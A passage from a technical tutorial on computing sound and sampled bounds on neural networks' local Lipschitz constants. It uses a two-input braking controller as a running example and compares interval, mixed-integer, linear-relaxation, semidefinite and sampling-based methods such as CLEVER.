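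The gradient ranges can also tighten the bound with little extra computation. Both ranges are positive, so z rises with each input everywhere in the box. Evaluating the network at the corners (0.5, −0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) therefore gives the exact range of z, [1, 5]. This lowers the softmax factor to 0.197 and the bound on how fast p(brake) can change to 5 × 0.197 = 0.983. If an input's gradient range includes both signs, the corner that minimises z is no longer certain, and the shortcut fails for that input.

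### One neuron counted as both on and off

The rest of the error comes from the unstable neuron. For a given slope d, the gradient is (2 − d, 2 + d). The first entry, for closing speed, reaches 2 only if the neuron is off (d = 0), and the second, for proximity, reaches 3 only if it is on (d = 1). The interval method bounds each entry separately and adds 2 and 3 to get 5, although the neuron can't be both off and on at the same input. Adding the entries first would give (2 − d) + (2 + d) = 4 for every d. RecurJac uses this idea for entries whose sign is known.

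*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of error the dependency problem. Its simplest example is x − x, which is always 0, although interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1]. The problem can also arise in a network with a single input. If two ReLU neurons both receive x and the output subtracts one from the other, the network computes zero everywhere, but at x = 0 interval arithmetic bounds its slope only by [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

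Cutting the input box into smaller boxes does not always bring the bound down to the exact constant. Zhou and colleagues state a theorem that their interval method can approach this constant to any accuracy for ReLU networks in general position. The braking controller is in general position, but it is a counterexample. On the diagonal where a2 = 0, its Clarke gradient is only the segment from (2, 2) to (1, 3), where every vector has norm 4. The interval product is the whole rectangle [1, 2] × [2, 3], which includes the vector (2, 3) with norm 5. The theorem relies on a lemma that treats these two sets as equal. However finely one divides the input box, the diagonal still runs through a small box at the corner (0.5, −0.5), where p changes fastest, so the bound on p(brake) can fall to 0.983 but no further.

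Even with this loss, the interval bound under the maximum norm never exceeds the product of the layer norms, as long as no activation slope exceeds 1. The backward pass tracks the largest absolute value each gradient entry can take, and each layer multiplies the sum of these values by at most its norm, which is the largest row sum of its absolute weights.

Under the Euclidean norm, the interval bound can be larger than the product of the layer norms. For example, suppose the first layer has rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the output row is (1, 1)/√2. Both layers have norm 1, so the product is 1. If both hidden neurons are unstable, the gradient entries lie in [0, 1] and [−1/2, 1/2], and the interval bound is √1.25, or about 1.12. Both bounds are sound, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

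### How errors grow with depth

*Relaxation-Informed Training* explains that interval ranges become looser from layer to layer because each layer's calculation ignores how its inputs depend on one another and starts from ranges that are already too wide. If every layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the biases keep all neurons on, then two layers together double each input and add a constant, so the true ranges become twice as wide. Interval arithmetic doubles the widths at each layer, so its ranges become 4 times as wide. After ten layers, the true ranges are 32 times as wide as the input ranges, and the computed ranges are 1,024 times as wide.

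Overestimating a ReLU neuron's pre-activation range does not loosen the gradient bound as long as the computed range stays on one side of zero, because the slope is then still exactly 0 or 1. If the computed range crosses zero but the true range does not, the neuron is stable but gets the slope range [0, 1], and the backward pass carries this false uncertainty into every gradient entry that depends on the neuron. In a deep network this can happen to many neurons. With sigmoid or tanh, any widening of the pre-activation range usually widens the slope range a little.

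Training can keep the bound small. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* used interval bounds to make image classifiers insensitive to misleading cues, such as the colour of a patch on skin images, which revealed the label in the training data. The average measured sensitivity to changes in the patch was about 1.3, compared with 6,742 after ordinary training. However, the classifiers' accuracy fell quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. The researchers attribute this partly to interval bounds, which become uninformative in large networks. An engineer who receives a finished controller also cannot assume that it was trained this way.

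### When only one quantity varies

Suppose the obstacle's proximity x2 is known to be 0 and the closing speed x1 varies from 0.5 to 1.5. Then z = 2x1 + 1 up to x1 = 1, and z = x1 + 2 beyond it. The probability changes fastest at x1 = 0.5, where z is 2 and has slope 2. The exact local Lipschitz constant of p(brake) is therefore 2 × 0.105 = 0.210.

The interval method gives a slope range of [1, 2] for z. The upper end is exact because there is only one gradient entry, so the method cannot treat the unstable neuron as off for one entry and on for another. The forward pass still overestimates the range of z, giving [1.5, 4] instead of [2, 3.5]. This raises the softmax factor from 0.105 to 0.149 and the bound on the slope of p(brake) to 0.298. Since the slope of z is always positive, evaluating z at the two ends of the input interval again gives its exact range, which makes the bound exact too.

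| Bound on the local Lipschitz constant of p(brake) | Both inputs vary | Only x1 varies |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, softmax factor 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Interval gradient, interval range of z | 1.25 | 0.298 |
| Interval gradient, exact range of z | 0.983 | 0.210 |
| Exact constant | 0.786 | 0.210 |

A single parameter t can also move several inputs at once. If t shifts the state along the line x(t) = c + tv, then z changes with t at the rate ∇z · v, the directional derivative of z along v. Replacing x by c + tv in the first layer gives a network with the single input t, first-layer weights W_1 v and first-layer biases W_1 c + b_1. The algorithm then applies unchanged. The result is a rate per unit of t, so it depends on the length of v.

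Suppose that closing speed and proximity rise together from the corner (0.5, −0.5) to the corner (1.5, 0.5). With c = (1, 0), v = (1, 1) and t from −0.5 to 0.5, the pre-activations are a1 = 1.5 + 2t and a2 = 0. The unstable neuron drops out because its weight on t is zero. The logit difference is 3 + 4t, with slope 4 and range [1, 5], and the bound on p(brake) is 4 × 0.197 = 0.786, which is exact. Computing the gradient ranges over the box first and multiplying by v afterwards would give [1, 2] + [2, 3] = [3, 5] for the slope of z, so it is better to multiply v into the first layer before introducing any intervals.

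This line runs along the kink where a2 = 0, so the two-input network is not differentiable anywhere on it. We therefore can't skip the kinks as we can in a box, where smooth points surround them. The bound still holds because of Clarke's chain rule, which Zhou and colleagues use in their proofs. By this rule, every slope of z along the line is either a product g · v, with g in the Clarke gradient, or an average of such products. Here all these products equal 4.

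If the path is curved, its direction changes with t, so we need a range for the direction as well as for the gradient. A similar problem arises with a control barrier function, a function of the state whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones, because its rate of change along the system's motion is a directional derivative whose direction depends on the state. For neural barrier functions, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) multiplies weights by bounds on the activation slopes, as in the third step above, but uses bounds that are linear functions instead of constants.

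### Kinks in automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient in software, applies the chain rule with one fixed slope for ReLU at zero. This gives the wrong slope at x = 0 for 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an example from Jordan and Dimakis. If s and t are the slopes of the two ReLUs at zero, the chain rule gives 2 − s − t. The software sets both to 0 and gets 2, but the true slope is 1, which requires s + t = 1.

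In that example the computed slope is too large, which would not endanger a guarantee, but a computed slope can also be too small. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and the chain rule gives its slope as s + t. The software sets both s and t to 0 at x = 0, so it returns a slope of 0 there, although the true slope is 1. A program that treated this value as the maximum slope would wrongly certify that the output cannot change.

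Interval arithmetic avoids this danger by giving each ReLU the slope range [0, 1] whenever its pre-activation range contains zero. Both formulas then give [0, 2], which contains the true slope of 1. The bound of 2 is sound but loose, because interval arithmetic treats s and t as independent.

If the pre-activation range only touches zero at one end, a single slope is enough. We can replace the ReLU with the identity function (slope 1) if the pre-activation is never negative in the box, and with the constant 0 (slope 0) if it is never positive. Neither replacement changes the network's output anywhere in the box.

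### Rounding errors

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A rounding error in the last digit of a bound is usually harmless, but an error in the sign of a pre-activation can make a program treat a neuron as always on or always off when it could be either. Zhou and colleagues built such a case from a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, using a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around a point where both hidden pre-activations are zero. The first output's true Lipschitz constant on that box is 0.323. Three programs based on sound methods, including Fast-Lip and LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis's program for exact constants), returned 0.041, which is 87 percent too low.

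With the weights that Zhou and colleagues published, the gradient norm is 0.041 if both hidden neurons are on and 0.323 if only the first is on. The programs must therefore have treated the second neuron as on throughout the box, although it is off in part of it. Single-precision arithmetic would explain this error. The coordinates of the box's centre are about −4.8 and −7.4, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Adding or subtracting a radius of 10⁻⁷ leaves these coordinates unchanged after rounding, so the box shrinks to a single point.

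Outward rounding guards against rounding error. After each operation, the program rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. With ten digits of precision, the number e becomes [2.718281828, 2.718281829]. Using outward rounding, Zhou and colleagues obtained the correct upper bound of 0.323 before dividing the box.

For boxes of ordinary size, the error is much smaller. On a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and a box of radius 0.001, Fast-Lip's result was too low by about six parts in 100 million. In that test, outward rounding took 2.4 seconds in Python and 0.16 seconds in C++, while Fast-Lip took less than a millisecond. A controller with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons needs far fewer operations, so there is little reason to omit outward rounding from a final certificate.

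The controller also rounds when it runs. Outward rounding makes the bound valid for the network as a mathematical function, but the vehicle's software computes a slightly different function, whose output changes in tiny steps. Between two very close inputs, one step can be larger than the change the Lipschitz constant allows. If rounding shifts each computed probability by at most e, two computed probabilities differ by at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the inputs, plus 2e.

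## Tighter and exact bounds and what they cost

For the braking controller, interval arithmetic gave a bound of 1.25 on how fast p(brake) can change, or 0.983 with an exact range for z. The true constant is 0.786, so this looseness is tolerable. In a deeper network, the interval bound can become too large to use. Other sound methods give tighter bounds, and some find the true constant, but they take longer, and the exact ones do not finish on large networks.

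### Why no fast method is always accurate

Computing the exact Euclidean constant of a ReLU network was already known to be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the network's size. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for the maximum norm and the 1-norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the constant closely if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This widely believed hypothesis states that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, in less than exponential time.

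Let d be the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. Under the hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c > 0. The error factor that a fast method can guarantee must therefore grow almost in proportion to d. The proof links the constant to the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no edge between any two of them, which is equally hard to approximate.

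The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so a fast method may still be accurate on a particular network. It is also less of an obstacle for controllers with few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the kinks lie along n lines, which cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 100 neurons there are up to 5,051 pieces, and a program can compute the gradient in each. With ten inputs, 100 neurons can produce about 19 trillion pieces.

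### An exact answer from a mixed-integer program

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the largest gradient norm by solving a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and standard solvers exist for it.

Each unstable neuron gets a variable s that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. If its pre-activation a lies in [l, u], the forward pass needs the constraint

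l(1 − s) ≤ a ≤ us.

With s = 1 this forces a to be between 0 and u, and with s = 0 between l and 0. In the backward pass, the neuron multiplies the incoming gradient entry g by its slope, which is s. The product y = gs is not linear, but if g lies in [L, U], four linear inequalities determine it:

Ls ≤ y ≤ Us

g − U(1 − s) ≤ y ≤ g − L(1 − s)

When s = 0, the first line makes y zero, and when s = 1, the second line makes y equal to g. The absolute values in the norm need similar constraints. Both passes share the same s, so a neuron cannot count as on for one gradient entry and off for another, as the interval method wrongly allowed. In the braking controller, the second unit has −(1 − s) ≤ a2 ≤ s, and the gradient of z is (2 − s, 2 + s). The program returns the exact norm, 4.

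With k unstable neurons, the solver may have to work through 2^k combinations. Stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting every s take any value from 0 to 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, called LipLP, which is quick to solve and also gives an upper bound.

LipMIP requires a piecewise linear function, so it gives the Lipschitz constant of z but not of p. With two actions, one more step per piece gives the exact constant of p. Within a piece, the gradient norm of z is fixed and p(1 − p) is largest where z is closest to zero, which a linear program can find. Multiplying the gradient norm by this largest p(1 − p) gives a value for each piece, and the largest of these values is the constant of p. The braking controller's box has two pieces. Both have gradient norm 4 and a smallest z of 1, at the corner (0.5, −0.5), so both give 0.786. This method doesn't work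 with three or more actions, because the gradient of a probability then combines several logit gradients with weights that change within a piece.

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far other sound methods overshoot on two groups of networks. The first group classified handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. These networks had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and were tested over input boxes of size 0.1. The second group had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and was tested over the whole unit cube.

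| Method | Digits: excess over exact | Digits: time | Ten inputs: excess over exact | Ten inputs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | 39% | 0.23 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip (plain intervals) | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP (semidefinite) | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| Layer-norm product | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

They also tested estimates from sampled gradients, which are not upper bounds. The ranking of the bounds depends on the box. LipSDP covers all possible inputs, so its bound is the same whatever the size of the box. Over the unit cube, the methods that rely on knowing which neurons are on or off could determine this for few neurons, and LipSDP overestimated far less than they did.

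### Linear bounds on the backward pass

Methods that use linear relaxations lie between plain intervals and exact programs. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation in [l, u], the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, bounds the output between two linear functions of the input, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute. Substitution also allows contributions from the same input to cancel, which plain intervals do not.

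*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* extends bound propagation from outputs to gradients. It treats the backward pass as a second graph attached to the network. This graph starts from the last weight matrix, multiplies by slopes and weights, and ends in the gradient norm. Its two nonlinear steps are taking absolute values in the norm and multiplying an incoming gradient entry g by a neuron's slope d.

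The product needs no relaxation if the neuron is stable, because d is then 0 or 1. If the neuron is unstable, gd can be anywhere between 0 and g. When the sign of g is known, 0 and g are themselves linear bounds. When g ranges over [L, U] with L negative and U positive, the method uses the lines

upper: U(g − L)/(U − L)

lower: L(U − g)/(U − L).

No other pair of valid lines is tighter at any point of the range. For L = −1.5, U = 1.5 and g = 1, the true product lies in [0, 1], but the lines give [−0.25, 1.25].

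RecurJac is the special case with horizontal lines. In the same example, it allows the product to be anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5], whatever g is. This wide range loosens the bound, and because the lines don't depend on g, errors that would have cancelled in earlier layers also stay in the bound. RecurJac also uses horizontal lines for many stable neurons that need no relaxation, if the incoming gradient could have either sign.

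For the braking controller, the linear method gives the exact bound of 4 on the gradient norm of z, while the interval method gave 5, because the second unit's unknown slope cancels when the linear method adds the two gradient entries.

The range of z improves too, but not to the exact one. Since a2 lies in [−1, 1], the upper line for the second unit is (a2 + 1)/2, and

z ≥ 2a1 − (a2 + 1)/2 = 1.5x1 + 2.5x2 + 1.

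The right-hand side is smallest at the corner (0.5, −0.5), where it is 0.5. The true minimum of z is 1, and intervals gave a lower bound of 0. The new bound is 0.5 too low because a2 is zero at this corner, while the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU. With z at least 0.5, p(brake) is at least 0.622, the softmax factor is 0.235, and the bound on the constant is 4 × 0.235 = 0.940. Evaluating z at two opposite corners would again give its exact range, which lowers the bound on the constant to 0.786.

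### Splitting on unstable neurons

That shortcut fails when a slope can have either sign, but branch and bound still works. The program picks an unstable neuron and bounds the "off" and "on" cases separately. In each case the neuron is linear, so it needs no relaxation. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole box.

Splitting on the sign of a2 separates the braking controller's two linear pieces. The bound on each piece is 0.786, which is exact. Cutting the input box into smaller boxes, by contrast, could not bring the interval bound below 0.983.

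In a larger network, the program keeps a list of cases and repeatedly splits those with the largest bounds. It can stop at any time, because the largest bound on the list is always valid. The 2022 method chooses a neuron by multiplying the area between each neuron's two lines, (U − L)²/2, by the weight of that neuron's term in the final bound. The number of cases can still double with every neuron. LipBaB, from 2021, also splits into cases but bounds each one with intervals. It reaches the exact constant if it runs long enough, but it has to examine more cases because its bounds are looser.

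### Accuracy and time on trained networks

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* reports a comparison on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. The figures are averages over 100 test images, and they bound how fast any single logit can change in the maximum norm:

| Method (2022 comparison) | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
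| LipMIP, stopped early | 14,219 | 121 s |
| Layer-norm product | 3,257 | under 0.01 s |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 s |
| LipBaB, stopped early | 948 | 63 s |
| Linear bounds | 688 | 5 s |
| Linear bounds with branching | 397 | 52 s |

Stopping LipMIP early still gives a valid bound, but here that bound was more than four times the layer-norm product, which takes almost no time to compute. Branching reduced the linear bound by 42 percent on this network. On a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, it reduced the bound by only 0.3 percent, from 5,473 to 5,459, and the run took 60 seconds instead of 8. In a network of that size, a minute of branching resolves too few of the unstable neurons to tighten the bound much.

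The largest networks in the tests had six layers. For the one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the layer-norm product was 365 million, RecurJac's relaxation gave 12.5 million, and linear bounds gave 1.05 million in 30 seconds. The last figure is 348 times smaller than the product but still too large to be a useful guarantee. A probability changes at most half as fast as the fastest-changing logit, so the bound on a probability is about 525,000. Since no probability can change by more than 1, this bound is informative only if every pixel changes by less than two millionths of its range. One brightness step in an ordinary image is about 2,000 times larger than that.

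Experiments on synthetic data are closer to the situation of a controller. The networks had 16 inputs, and for one of them, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, the researchers varied the radius of the box:

| Radius | Layer-norm product | LipSDP | RecurJac | Linear | Linear with branching | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.05 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
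| 0.1 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 16.3 | not found in 1,000 s |
| 0.2 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 65.3 | 40.3 | 32.7 | not found in 1,000 s |

On the smallest box, all the local methods reached the exact constant. On the widest, RecurJac and the linear method without branching gave looser bounds than the layer-norm product, and LipSDP, a global method, gave the lowest bound. A relaxation that is tighter at every neuron does not always give a tighter final bound. On a smaller network of the same kind, RecurJac gave 15.45 and the linear method gave 16.00, which branching then reduced to the exact 15.42. All these bounds are sound, so one can run several methods and keep the smallest result. If the box is wide, splitting it into smaller boxes and taking the largest of their bounds may help more than a better relaxation.

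The methods also differ in how well they handle depth. For an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, the layer-norm product gave a bound of 181 and RecurJac gave 195. LipSDP gave 49 after half an hour, while linear bounds gave 36 in 22 seconds, or 30 with a minute of branching.

### Proving that an output only rises

Bounds on the gradient entries can also show whether an output only rises or only falls as one input increases. The 2022 experiments include such a test on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, the researchers let one feature vary over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. A positive lower bound on the slope over that whole range proves that the output rises with the feature.

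| Feature | Proved rising, RecurJac | Proved rising, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the output falls for anyone. A case without a proof remains open because the slope may change sign or the bound may be too loose.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* describes the output in this test as the predicted confidence in a high income. But by the paper's definitions, the gradient is of the last layer's score, which is a logit. The probability of a high income can fall even as its logit rises, for example if that logit has slope 1 and the low-income logit has slope 2. Testing the difference between the logits avoids this problem. In the braking controller, plain intervals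 are enough to prove that both slopes of z are positive throughout the box, so p(brake) rises with both inputs there.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, published in 2019, does not track gradients. It compares two arbitrary inputs and follows the differences between them through the network. If a neuron's slope always lies in [α, β], a difference Δv in its pre-activation and the resulting difference Δφ in its output satisfy

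(Δφ − αΔv)(Δφ − βΔv) ≤ 0.

The method multiplies each neuron's product by a weight λ ≥ 0 and adds up the results. It looks for the smallest L such that L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² plus this sum is never negative, whatever values the differences take. For any actual pair of inputs the sum is zero or less, so L²‖Δx‖² is at least ‖Δy‖², and L is a sound Lipschitz bound. Requiring a quadratic expression never to be negative is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which makes the search for L a semidefinite program.

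The original LipSDP used the same slope range for every neuron, usually [0, 1], and one large matrix for all layers. It therefore gave only global constants, and its running time rose steeply with depth. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2025, removes both restrictions. It works through the network one layer at a time and carries forward a matrix M that summarises the layers already processed. M starts as the identity matrix. At a layer with weight matrix W, the method takes four steps:

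1. The square roots of the diagonal entries of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ bound how fast each neuron's pre-activation can change with the network's input.
2. These rates, together with the neurons' values at the centre of the region, give ranges for the pre-activations and hence for the slopes.
3. A small semidefinite program, which involves the weights of only two consecutive layers, chooses the weights λ for this layer.
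4. The chosen weights and slope ranges determine the next M.

After the last hidden layer, the bound for the whole network is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ, where W is now the output weight matrix. The method loses tightness in the third step, which sets λ using only the next layer, whereas LipSDP optimises all layers together. Splitting the large matrix condition into these smaller ones does not itself loosen the bound.

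The method has three variants. "Acc" chooses a separate λ for every neuron, "Fast" uses one λ per layer, and "CF" replaces the small program with a formula. The formula requires slope ranges that start or end at zero, so CF assigns the range [0, 1] even to a neuron that is always on, which discards part of the local information. The method can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs, which suits a controller whose inputs are different physical quantities.

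Xu and Sivaranjani first tested networks with random weights, five inputs and up to 25 layers. Acc's bounds were about as tight as LipSDP's, and its running time grew only linearly with depth. LipSDP did not finish within an hour on networks of 30 to 70 layers, so they split those networks into blocks of ten layers, ran LipSDP on each block and multiplied the results. Acc took about as long on one processor core as this split version did on three. Acc's bound was more than 10 million times lower than the split version's for 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than a billion times lower for 60 layers of 120 neurons.

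Such ratios arise where the network's output barely changes over the chosen region, so they are weak evidence about trained controllers. The test with shrinking regions has the same limitation. In that test, the bounds approached the gradient norm at the centre, which was 0.0015 for a random 30-layer network, while the layer-norm product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The Acc bound fell sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25, and the Fast bound did so at 1/125.

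All these results are for the Euclidean norm. In the braking controller, the layer norms are √2 and √5, and their product, √10 ≈ 3.16, already equals the exact Euclidean constant of z, so a semidefinite method cannot improve it. Multiplying by the softmax factor of 0.197 gives a bound of 0.622 for p(brake) per unit of Euclidean distance. A unit change in the maximum norm can have Euclidean length √2, so the converted bound is 0.879, compared with the exact 0.786. With n inputs, the conversion multiplies the bound by √n, which is small for a controller with a few inputs but 28 for a 784-pixel image. Conversely, linear bounds suit the maximum norm and may be much looser under the Euclidean norm.

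The 2025 results show that depth alone no longer rules out a useful local bound. They concern other networks and another norm, so they do not show how much the bound of one million for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network could be lowered.

### Attention layers

None of these experiments included an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. LipMIP and LipBaB handle only piecewise linear networks. ECLipsE-Gen-Local covers feedforward networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave other architectures to future work. The graph-based linear method comes closest to covering attention, since it could in principle include any operation once someone derives linear bounds on its value and gradient. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues handled a small classifier with an attention layer, but they bound its outputs, not its gradients.

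A bounded input region matters more for an attention layer than for a ReLU network. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its global Lipschitz constant is always finite. Attention multiplies inputs by one another, so its slope can grow without limit. For example, take a sequence of three positions with values q, t and −t. The output at the first position is the average of these values, weighted by the softmax of the products q·q, q·t and −q·t. At q = 0, the derivative of this output with respect to q is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. No global Lipschitz constant exists, but if all values stay between −1 and 1, the constant is finite and one can look for a bound on it. Many transformers rescale values before attention, which can provide such limits, although the rescaling step has its own Lipschitz constant.

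### Replacing unstable neurons

If unstable neurons make the bounds loose, a developer can also reduce their number. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace the ReLU in some of these neurons with a linear function γa + ω, which needs no relaxation and whose slope and offset the network learns. They convert about 15 percent of the neurons in each layer, chosen for a wide pre-activation range and a large weight into the next layer, and retrain the network on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. An additional training penalty pushes the remaining unstable neurons towards being always on or always off.

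On a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the results were:

| Training | Local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy with a robustness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 65.95 | 80.13% | 36.7% |
| Interval bounds used in training | 20.82 | 61.47% | 49.5% |
| Grafting with the additional penalty | 16.63 | 71.09% | 52.0% |

The reported constant fell by three quarters, and accuracy fell by nine percentage points. The drop in the constant is not due to grafting alone, because the last row also includes the penalty, a second penalty that favours small weights, and the removal of 30 percent of the weights. The choice of neurons seems to matter little. When Han and Kim converted the neurons with the lowest scores instead of the highest, the constant was 17.49.

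They also state a lemma that replacing an unstable ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the true constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, so its constant is 0. Replacing the second ReLU with x/2 changes the output to |x|/2, which has constant 1/2. Grafting does reliably remove the relaxation error at the converted neuron.

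In the braking controller, for example, replacing the unstable ReLU with a2/2 + 1/4, the line halfway between its two linear bounds, makes z equal to 1.5x1 + 2.5x2 + 1.25 throughout the box. The gradient norm of z is still 4, and even plain intervals now give the exact constant of p(brake) if the software first merges the linear layers. But the smallest z drops from 1 to 0.75, so p(brake) at the corner falls from 0.731 to 0.679 and the constant rises from 0.786 to 0.872. This bound applies only to the modified controller, whose performance the engineer would have to test again.

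## Estimates from sampled gradients

Sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, whereas sound methods give an upper bound. A program picks points in the box, computes the gradient norm of the probability at each one and reports the largest. The constant is the supremum of the gradient norm over the box, so no sampled value can exceed it. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, and the method works for any network that software can differentiate, including one with attention layers. Random points almost never land on a kink, and *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) notes that PyTorch and similar software usually return a Clarke gradient even there.

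A safety certificate needs an upper bound because it must also hold at untested inputs. A bound that is too low makes the guarantee false, while one that is too high makes it weaker than it could be. In the braking controller's box, the largest gradient norm of p(brake) among 100 random points is typically about 0.715. Using this value as the constant would give a guarantee that p(brake) changes by at most 0.00715 when both inputs change by 0.01, but from the corner (0.5, −0.5) it changes by 0.00779.

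### How often samples miss the maximum

The gradient norm of p(brake) is 4p(1 − p), and its maximum over the box is 0.786, at that corner. It is within 10 percent of the maximum only where z is at most 1.21. This region is two small triangles that meet at the corner, with a combined area of 0.00826 in a box of area 1. The probability that 100 uniform samples all miss the region is (1 − 0.00826)^100, or about 44 percent. It takes 362 samples to hit it at least once with 95 percent probability.

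The share shrinks very quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a controller has n inputs and z rises linearly from 1 at one corner of the box to 5 at the opposite corner, with the same slope in every input. The gradient norm of z is then 4 for every n, and the constant of p is still 0.786. The gradient norm of p is within 10 percent of that constant only at points close to the first corner in all n coordinates. Such points make up 0.55 percent of the box for two inputs, about 1 in 97,000 for five and about 1 in 2.3 billion for ten. With ten inputs, the largest gradient norm of p among 1,000 samples is typically 0.46, which is 41 percent below the constant.

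Sampled gradients can support a proof if we also know how fast the gradient can change between samples. For a smooth network, a bound on the second derivatives limits this rate. A ReLU network has no such bound across its kinks, because the gradient jumps there.

### Gradient ascent on the gradient norm

A program can improve the points it has instead of drawing more. It computes the direction in which the gradient norm rises fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. Running this from several random starts usually gives a higher lower bound than random sampling with the same amount of computation. In the braking controller's box, the gradient norm of p rises as z falls, and z falls when either input falls, so every start leads to the corner (0.5, −0.5) and the exact value of 0.786.

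Gradient ascent cannot establish that 0.786 is the maximum, because it can also stop at a lower peak. This can happen when the program maximizes the rate at which p(brake) changes with proximity alone, in the smaller box with x1 from 0.75 to 1.25 and x2 from 0 to 0.5. If the search starts where the second hidden unit is on and accepts only small steps that raise the rate, it stops next to the kink at (1, 0) with a rate of 0.136, because the rate drops to 0.090 across the kink. The maximum is 0.140, at (0.75, 0).

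In a ReLU network, the gradient norm of a logit difference is constant within each linear piece, so it gives the search no direction to follow. The gradient norm of a probability p varies within a piece only through the factor p(1 − p), so the search moves towards p = 1/2, even if another piece nearby has much steeper logits.

### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to infer the maximum from samples that fall short of it. The name stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". CLEVER was designed for image classifiers, and its purpose is to estimate how far an input x0 can move before the predicted label changes. Let g be the logit of the predicted class minus that of another class. The method has six steps:

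1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x0.
2. Compute the dual norm of ∇g at each point.
3. Keep only the largest of these values, the batch maximum.
4. Repeat for 500 batches, which gives 500 batch maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable.
6. Take the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

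The CLEVER score is g(x0) divided by this estimate, or R if R is smaller. The label cannot change until g falls to zero. If the true constant replaced the estimate, the score would be a distance from x0 within which g stays above zero. If the estimate is too low, the score is too high, and the network looks more robust than it is.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most y as

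exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the endpoint, b sets the spread, and c sets how thinly the values are scattered near the endpoint. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape is Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull because a gradient norm with a finite maximum needs a distribution with a finite endpoint.

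The fit works well for p(brake). Near the corner, the share of the box whose gradient norm is within t of the maximum is roughly proportional to t², so the maxima of batches of 1,024 samples follow a reverse Weibull distribution with c = 2, b = 0.026 and a = 0.786. The average batch maximum is about 0.76, so the fit extrapolates by only 0.02.

Elsewhere, the assumptions can fail in several ways:

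- A bounded quantity can also lead to the Gumbel shape, which has no endpoint, if values near its maximum are extremely rare.
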